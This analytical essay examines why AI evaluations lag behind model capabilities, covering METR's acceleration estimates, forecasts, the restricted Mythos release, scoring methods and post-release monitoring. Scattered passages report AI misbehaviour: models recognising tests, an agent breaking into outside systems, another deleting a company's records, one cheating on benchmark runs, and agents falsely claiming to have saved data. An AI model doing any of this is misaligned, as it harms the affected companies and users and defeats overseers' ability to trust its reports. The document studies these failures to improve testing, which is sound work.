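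An assurance based on a model's limited ability goes out of date as models improve. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an assurance about July's models is weak evidence about the following spring's. An assurance based on good alignment could last longer, but giving one requires a test that can detect bad alignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on such tests. It claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment, but acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The September findings don't disprove the claim, since the models stayed on their assigned tasks and did not try to evade oversight. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and that nobody yet knows how to build alignment tests that represent real use. We don't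 know whether representative tests would have changed a decision, because the reviewers agreed that the risk was low.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions. The public version described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. According to that version, the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

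In November, METR concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration. It had calculated a factor of 1.97, so it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording mattered because two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra also points out that if AI doubles overall progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Her rough model puts that speedup at four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten by now.

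METR had much better evidence for this finding than for its October review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR metrics on model training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Including recent unreleased models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

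Better evidence did not remove the uncertainty. METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain unsure how to combine it. The interval, from 1.3 to 3, was too wide to establish whether the true factor was 1.97 or 2.03.

Anthropic already had the private estimate when it published the report, so evaluation lag isn't to blame for the public wording. A more precise method might have settled whether the company had crossed its threshold in July, but even METR had no such method in November.

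### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. On 5 March, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, she raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

Her January method was reasonable. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Continuing that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently.

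METR published its revised task set, which showed faster growth, 15 days after her forecast. Opus 4.5 came out about 13 months before the end of 2026, so the same starting point gives three very different forecasts:

| Trend used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 18 hours |
| Models since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 41 hours |
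| Models since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 109 hours |

The middle forecast is at the edge of Cotra's range, and the last is far outside it. If METR had finished the revision a month earlier, she would probably have given a higher median and a wider range. So the lag contributed to the error, but even with the new tasks, a forecaster would have had to choose which years to count.

Cotra revised her forecast after the February result for Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range allowed for anything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to about a thirteenfold increase. The measurement was too uncertain to overturn her forecast on its own, and she did not take the 12 hours literally. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people over eight hours, though it solved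 only four reliably. Other agents had built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

One effect of test saturation is that nobody can properly score Cotra's forecasts, and it is hard to say how wrong the January one was. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which looks close to her forecast of 24, but they used harder tasks because agents had saturated the older ones by May. In its June progress report, METR (2026) stated that agents could recreate some complex programs that would take humans weeks. This fits her March revision, but those tasks have unusually precise specifications, and Cotra had already put agents above 100 hours on such tasks.

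Some forecasts of research acceleration were also too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's interval starts at 1.3. Outsiders mostly lacked access to the evidence, since METR needed Anthropic's unreleased results for its estimate. A better public test would have helped only if Anthropic had run it on those models and published the scores.

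No decision is known to have depended on either forecast, so the practical effect is unknown. If Cotra's revision is right, a company that planned its security around 24-hour agents would have prepared too slowly.

### The price of holding back Mythos

Caution also has drawbacks, since it can limit who gets to use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. The organisations used it to secure their software under a programme named Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

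Anthropic gave up sales, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay among the company's commercially costly safety measures. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to take them. Customers outside the programme, such as a small company that wanted to find flaws in its own software, had to wait about two months, while the selected organisations could start at once.

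Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The jump in exploitation supports a temporary restriction, because a model that exploits flaws well can do serious damage with known ones. Defenders who had planned by the trend lost about seven months of preparation, and two months of restricted access gave them back less than a third of that.

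The evidence is weaker for keeping defenders from using the model to look for flaws. The more the model improved the search for flaws, the more defenders lost by waiting and the more attackers would have gained from access. A validated test of how much the model helped each side might have led Anthropic to admit more defenders sooner. It probably would not have led to an immediate general release, since the jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws was real. Evaluation lag may therefore have made the restriction too broad, but it does not explain why Anthropic restricted access at all.

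The safeguards on Fable 5 are harder to judge. When Anthropic tested them on its own incidents, the model's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents. That is good evidence that the safeguards can stop a long attack, but it doesn't show how often they interrupt legitimate work. As an invented example, suppose they send 5% of a security team's requests to the weaker model, and 90% of those requests are harmless. The team then gets a worse answer to 45 of every 1,000 requests with no gain in safety. Anthropic would need the real figures to decide whether to narrow the safeguards.

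Some delays happen because an evaluation worked. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI had tests and acted on the results, so this delay should not be attributed to evaluation lag.

### Who pays for better tests

Human time is usually the largest expense. Timing three people on each of METR's longest tasks would take at least 744 hours, which would cost at least $74,400 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. Running an agent costs much less. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for taking over AISI's hardest simulated network was $168, so 12 such runs cost about $2,000. Some agent tests are still too expensive for researchers, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* skipped a web-browsing test that would have cost $20,000.

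Expert review is harder to price because reviewers don't bill for much of it. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic also signed an initial eight-week agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four cyber incidents. One person working full time for eight weeks would cost $32,000 (320 hours at the same assumed rate of $100 an hour), but an investigation like this needs several people.

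| Work | Known size | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timing people on METR's longest tasks | At least 744 expert hours | METR and its donors |
| Building AISI's hardest network | Five months | AISI, and so British taxpayers |
| The skipped web-browsing test | An estimated $20,000 | Buyers, who have no score to consult |
| Assessing Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days of access, unpaid | METR for staff time, Anthropic for access |
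| Investigating the four cyber incidents | Eight weeks at first | METR's and Anthropic's staff, in time |

AI can do part of the review. To look for more incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read those. The search found no further cases of similar severity, which is reassuring, but the result depends on Claude's ability to recognise its own misbehaviour.

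Evidence that is easy to gather can also be poor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) ranks, by the effort required, ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research. Staff surveys, like the one METR criticised in Anthropic's February report, are among the easiest. Randomised trials that compare people with AI take significantly more work, and looking back at how well human oversight caught errors takes the most.

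Whether an expensive test is worth buying depends on what it might change:

value of a test = chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided if it does

If the $20,000 web-browsing test had a 5% chance of changing a decision, it would be worth running only if the change avoided a loss of more than $400,000. For a $168 run with the same chance, the avoided loss would only have to exceed $3,360. A buyer choosing between two similar browser agents might reasonably skip the $20,000 test, but a developer about to release one to millions of people should not.

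The calculation also depends on whose losses count. A developer that counts only its own losses will test too little, because other people bear part of the harm. The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted had no part in Anthropic's test and no say in how much Anthropic spent on making it safe.

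## Can evaluations be made to keep up?

Spending more on tests shortens the evaluation lag only if the money goes to the stage that causes it. *EarlyEval* (2026) aims to shorten the running stage by stopping an agent partway through a task and predicting from the steps so far whether it would have passed. Even if this halved a two-week run, it would save only one week out of the six months or so that an elaborate evaluation can take.

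Early stopping is also risky with an unfamiliar agent. A predictor based on older agents could wrongly predict failure for a new one that explores for a long time before it acts. In a safety test, stopping early would miss any harm that comes late in the run. Early stopping is therefore best suited to low-cost re-tests of a familiar type. More promising remedies change how testers connect, write or score a test, or try to do without one.

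### One interface for many agents

Most benchmarks come with software written for one kind of agent. To test another kind, somebody has to write code that presents the tasks in a form the agent accepts and converts its actions into a form the benchmark can score. That code may give the agent hidden help, for example by offering only the tools a task needs. The paper "General Agent Evaluation", as summarised by Koch and Wellbrock, argues that such hidden assumptions distort claims about how general an agent is. It calls for a unified protocol, so that nobody has to build special connecting code into each benchmark.

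With 30 agents and nine benchmarks, testers might need 270 separate connections. If each agent and benchmark connected once to a shared interface, testers would need 39, and a new agent would add one connection instead of nine.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes General AgentBench, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. Each benchmark runs as a separate server, and a program called the host keeps a list of every server's tools. The agent sees one long list of tools from all the domains and isn't told which domain its task comes from. When it calls a tool, the host passes the call to the right server and returns the result in a standard format.

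The long list is realistic, since a personal agent also has to find the right tool among many, but it makes a low score harder to interpret. An agent that could fix a bug with five coding tools might fail because it picked the wrong tool out of a hundred. The interface also suits some agents better than others. A browser agent that looks at the screen and clicks would need a translation layer, and if that layer replaced clicking with tool calls, the test would not measure the ability that makes the agent different.

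A common interface would make results easier to compare. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), Dong, Zhan and Hu examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, from seven AI labs. In a typical card, only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the lab's previous flagship, with the same benchmark, version, task selection and harness. A common interface would keep the harness the same, but labs could still change the other three.

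An interface does little for the design stage, because somebody still has to think of the tasks. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that wait for an event and then alert the user. In some of its tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the simulation ends. Without these traps, an agent could pass some tasks without watching anything, by always announcing the event nine and a half minutes into a ten-minute simulation. In another task, the agent must alert the user when a post gets 100 more likes, so it has to remember how many the post had at the start. Even with these tasks, the test compresses into ten minutes a job that could last for days in real use.

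Reusing published material saves more of the design work. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) argues that open tasks, environments and tools let builders put their effort into domain expertise and validation. But a builder who reuses a task also inherits its faults. Scorers need the most care, since OSWorld's designers reported spending twice as much effort on the scorer for each computer-use task as on the task itself.

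### Scores with room at the top

When agents saturate a test, the usual response is to write harder tasks. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* urges METR to write tasks that take between 16 hours and five days, and notes that Claude Opus 4.6 passes 98% of METR's 82 shortest tasks, which take people up to four minutes. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and cost $320,000 at $100 an hour, and agents might soon pass those tasks too.

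Dong and colleagues argue that much benchmark saturation comes from how agents are scored. Most agent benchmarks record only a pass or a fail, so small differences between agents disappear in the noise, and an agent that does far better than the reference solution gets the same credit as one that barely matches it. The researchers re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks to measure both problems.

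On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten agents were within 3.6 percentage points of each other in September 2026, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. Errors in the tests were larger than these gaps. When other researchers applied stricter tests, 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions failed. Correcting the scores reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, but so did deleting the same share of passes at random. The exact order of neighbours on the leaderboard therefore means very little. The benchmark still had unsolved tasks, since the top ten together solved only 91% of them. Better checks, more tasks and reporting groups instead of exact ranks would help.

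The clearest evidence of lost credit comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with continuous scores. Its official score splits the top ten models into three tiers, or statistically distinguishable groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant.

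They then tested whether a higher pass mark would solve the problem, using 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later:

| Scoring rule | Tiers in the earlier top ten | Tiers in the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark tuned to the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
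| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Each pass mark separated models in one range of ability but not in the others. This supports the claim that raising the pass mark on the same tasks only changes which models the test can separate. Dong and colleagues did not simulate adding new, harder tasks, so the result doesn't show that such tasks are useless. They also had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 of the later models. When they used only the 32 with verifiable dates, the later top ten still split into three tiers with the graded score and formed a single tier with the median-human mark.

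Their graded score compares the agent's result, J, with a baseline and a reference:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

G is 1 if the work is valid and 0 if it isn't. The baseline earns 0, the reference earns 1, and no task can earn more than 3. Suppose an agent has to speed up a database query that takes 80 seconds, and an expert's version takes 20 seconds. An agent that gets it down to 10 seconds earns log(10/80)/log(20/80), which is 1.5. Other results would score as follows:

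| Agent's result | Pass or fail against the expert | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Fail | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | Pass | 1 |
| 10 seconds | Pass | 1.5 |
| 1 second | Pass | 3 (3.16 before the limit) |
| 5 seconds, with wrong data | Fail | 0 |

The score is logarithmic, so halving the time is worth 0.5 whether the agent goes from 80 seconds to 40 or from 20 to 10. Dong and colleagues show that only a logarithm meets two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, and the credits for successive improvements should add up. The logarithm also keeps a few tasks from dominating the total. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of a simple linear score but only 11% of the logarithmic one.

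The limit of 3 is a convention that guards against a weak reference. In one task on SWE-fficiency, another speed-up benchmark, the expert had made the code only 0.1% faster. Without the limit, this task alone would have made up a third of the total score.

The baseline and reference solutions anchor the scale. Testers fix them on a stated date and keep them so that later versions of the benchmark can use the same scale. Because computers get faster, testers run the anchor solutions again on the machine they use for the agents, and use only the ratios. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, and linked the two by re-running three reference agents. The accuracy was within 1 to 3 points of what they would have got by re-running every old model. Linking benchmarks this way could save METR much of the work of re-testing old models on new tasks.

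Graded scoring helps most where agents often beat the reference. On AlgoTune, which also measures speed, it raised the number of tiers in the top ten from two to three. The number stayed at four on SWE-fficiency and fell from four to three on MLE-bench, a machine-learning test where pass-or-fail scoring already separated agents well. Only 3.7% of runs on METR's tasks beat the human reference, so few could earn extra credit.

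Models with the same pass rate can differ widely in how well they do a task, as a small new experiment shows. Dong and colleagues ran four models on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, three times each, for about $115 in total. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate. All their runs passed a portfolio task that asks for faster code, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. The fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, cheated in two runs, which were detected because their numbers stood out in the printed results. With only three runs per task, the experiment is better evidence about single tasks than about which model is best overall.

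Graded scoring keeps a test useful for longer, which postpones the next round of design. It also makes the choice of reference matter more and gives agents a new score to game, so the validity check has to be strict. For a new type of agent, the bigger limitation is that many jobs, such as replying to a landlord, have no natural quantity like running time to measure. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench compare a quantity with a threshold, but found none in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and a customer-service test. An inbox agent might be graded on how quickly it sorts messages, but that score wouldn't show whether it can be trusted with them.

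### Tests that AI writes, and experts who write once

AI would shorten the longest stage of the lag if it could design sound evaluations. But in the November trial by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. Although the models got better marks for design, their evaluations won't shorten the lag if nobody runs them.

A weakness in an earlier model may help explain the result. In June, METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task. Designing an evaluation consists largely of such choices. Opus 5.5 is newer and may be better at them, but the verdict on usefulness gives little reason to rely on it yet.

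AI-drafted tasks could save time even while most are unusable, if people can check them quickly. Suppose a person needs 20 hours to write a sound task and two hours to check a draft. Drafts then save time if more than one in ten is usable, ignoring the time taken to produce them. This assumes that the checker recognises a bad draft. A model's drafts may leave out the same dangers that are missing from its other work, and a reviewer who sees a tidy set of tasks may not notice the gap.

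Dong and colleagues propose that models draft the code that scores a task and that people audit it. Models would then take no part in the scoring, so an agent could not persuade a model judge to raise its score. They describe this as a design position, not a finding. It seems sensible for a new type of agent, because errors in fixed code are easier to find and correct than inconsistencies in a judge's scoring.

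Another approach has human experts design the tests, but only once. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes that experts write down what they know before testing starts, including the traps to set, the rules to check and the guidelines for scoring. Software then uses this material to test many agents and versions. It holds long, adversarial conversations with each agent, records the tool calls, and has several AI "jurors" with different perspectives score the result.

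Bousetouane tested the method on agents in finance, healthcare and code generation. The study covered 47 combinations of agent and evaluator, each with ten runs of 50 turns, or 23,500 turns. At one minute per turn, a person would need about ten weeks of full-time work to read them. The software found failures that a scorer reading only the final answer would miss. Some agents claimed to have saved or updated something without calling the tool that does it, and others skipped a compulsory check.

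These findings are more convincing than the jurors' scores. A tool call either appears in the record or doesn't, so the result doesn't depend on how clever the evaluating model is, which is why smaller, cheaper models could find faults in agents built on leading ones. But whether a refusal was helpful is a matter of judgement, and several jurors can share the same bias. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software, so an independent trial would be valuable. It should include faults that experts have planted in secret, because a list of faults found doesn't show how many the software missed.

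Reusing traps reduces the time experts spend scoring each agent after the first. It saves little time on the first agent of a new type, because experts can only write traps for failures they know or can imagine. Traps written for a finance agent without long-term memory would probably not include a false record that causes trouble three weeks later. Old traps can also give false confidence if developers train their agents to pass them.

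### Predicting a result that nobody has measured

A tester in a hurry may try to skip the new test and predict its result from old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes this possible by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a narrower index of mathematics tests, and the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. In the mathematics index, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

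p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. A computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the known results together. No model has to take every test, because models that took some of the same tests link the rest. Epoch AI then stretched the scale so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to match the ECI.

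Predicting a missing result means estimating the benchmark's a and b from other models' scores, then combining them with the new model's ability. Suppose a model with ability 140 scores 50% on a benchmark and a model with ability 150 scores 73%. Then b is 140 and a is about 0.1. If a new model's results on other benchmarks put its ability at 160, its predicted score is σ(0.1 × 20), or 88%. If its true ability could be 5 points higher or lower, the prediction ranges from 82% to 92%. Real predictions are less certain, because a and b are estimates too.

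This method suits a stronger agent of a known type, because earlier agents' results already show how hard the benchmark is. Hardy and colleagues had some success using a related method to predict rankings on held-out benchmarks. A test for a new type of agent has no earlier results from which to estimate a and b. A single number for ability also can't represent what is new about the agent, since a model has the same ECI score in a chat window as in an always-on agent that controls a bank account.

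Epoch AI's own results show how predictions can go wrong even for models. It checked whether progress had sped up on four measures and found strong evidence that it had on three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Progress was steady on the fourth, which is based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Applying the faster trend to this measure would probably have overestimated progress. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could have been too small to detect, but Epoch AI also warns that the three faster measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Naam found a still wider gap for real work when comparing ECI-based time horizons with company data.

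METR already relies on inference when its tests are too easy to measure a model's ability. It gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but the model did too well for the tasks to set one. METR concluded that the results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The conclusion is plausible, but an assessment that relies on the trend is a poor way to detect a break in it.

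The same applies to evidence from the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, it called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that a computer can check. It based this mainly on one competition task and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Inference from such evidence replaces most of the work of designing and running tests, but the result can still take a long time to reach the public. METR's observations date from 23 September, but it published them on 9 November, 47 days later. By then it had published its broader assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, and it referred readers to that instead.

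### Evidence from use

Evaluators can take tasks from real work instead of writing them. OpenAI's success rates on research tasks, for example, came from jobs its own staff had given to agents. This evidence is realistic, but evaluators don't control which jobs people hand over. If employees give an agent harder work as it improves, its success rate may stay flat even though its ability is growing. The rate may also rise without any improvement in the agent if employees learn to avoid its weaknesses.

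METR's pilot study in November 2026 avoided this problem by giving all participants the same long task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports that they had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

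The random assignment makes it unlikely that better programmers chose the better model. The measure also includes the human's contribution, which a test of the agent alone leaves out. But the study used one task with an unusually clear goal, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It is also slow to repeat, because 20 participants would need 160 hours of active work. One open-ended task can serve several generations of models, which saves design time, but the participants' hours offset some of that saving.

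Developers can use staged release to collect evidence from ordinary users. They first give an agent to a small group, or switch off some of its abilities, and expand access if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT agent without memory in 2025 are examples. Staged release exposes fewer people to an agent's risks while testers catch up, but it doesn't shorten any stage of the lag.

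A small first stage limits the damage from common faults but reveals little about rare ones. Suppose 50 owners each give an agent 20 jobs a day, and it leaks a password in one job out of 1,000, or about once a day. If leaks take two weeks to discover, about 14 will have happened by the time anyone finds the first. With 50,000 owners, there would be about 14,000. But if the agent leaks a password in only one job out of 100,000, the group of 50 will have a leak about once every 100 days, and the developer may well have expanded access before then.

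Early users may also differ from later ones. Security professionals notice odd behaviour that other people would miss, and attackers have less reason to target 50 owners than 50,000. Unnoticed harm distorts the figures too. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent jobs without a leak put the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.1%. If owners notice only one leak in ten, 3,000 jobs without a reported leak put the bound at only 1%. Staging is harder still with an agent like OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines, because its developer has limited control over who installs it.

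Developers can also monitor an agent after release and block some harmful actions as they happen. Koch and Wellbrock offer a way to tell which ones. A live check works if software can see the action before it takes effect, apply a clear rule to it, and step in early enough without spoiling the task. If any of these conditions fails but the records are good enough, an auditor can only reconstruct afterwards what happened. For an inbox agent, the results might be:

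| Event | Earliest likely detection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a stored password to a stranger | Before the email leaves | Software can recognise the password |
| The agent makes an unwise promise to a landlord | After the landlord replies | No clear rule separates wise promises from unwise ones |
| A false record planted in memory changes a payment weeks later | After the payment | Each step looks normal by itself |

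Live checks are still unreliable, even for actions they could in principle stop. Koch and Wellbrock report that in a study called WebGuard, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. ToolSafe, a system that checks an agent's steps before they take effect, reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, but about a third still went through. People are not a complete backup either, because research on automation that Bousetouane cites finds that passive monitoring can make them less aware of the situation and worse at stepping in.

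When a live check misses a failure, evidence from use comes only after the failure has harmed somebody, and someone still has to find it in the records. Anthropic took until August 2026 to find the January run in which Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Bousetouane adds that logs contain few examples of rare but serious failures and none of situations that haven't occurred. Replaying old conversations can show whether a new version repeats a known mistake, but testing an inbox agent against a new kind of attack requires somebody to invent the attack first.
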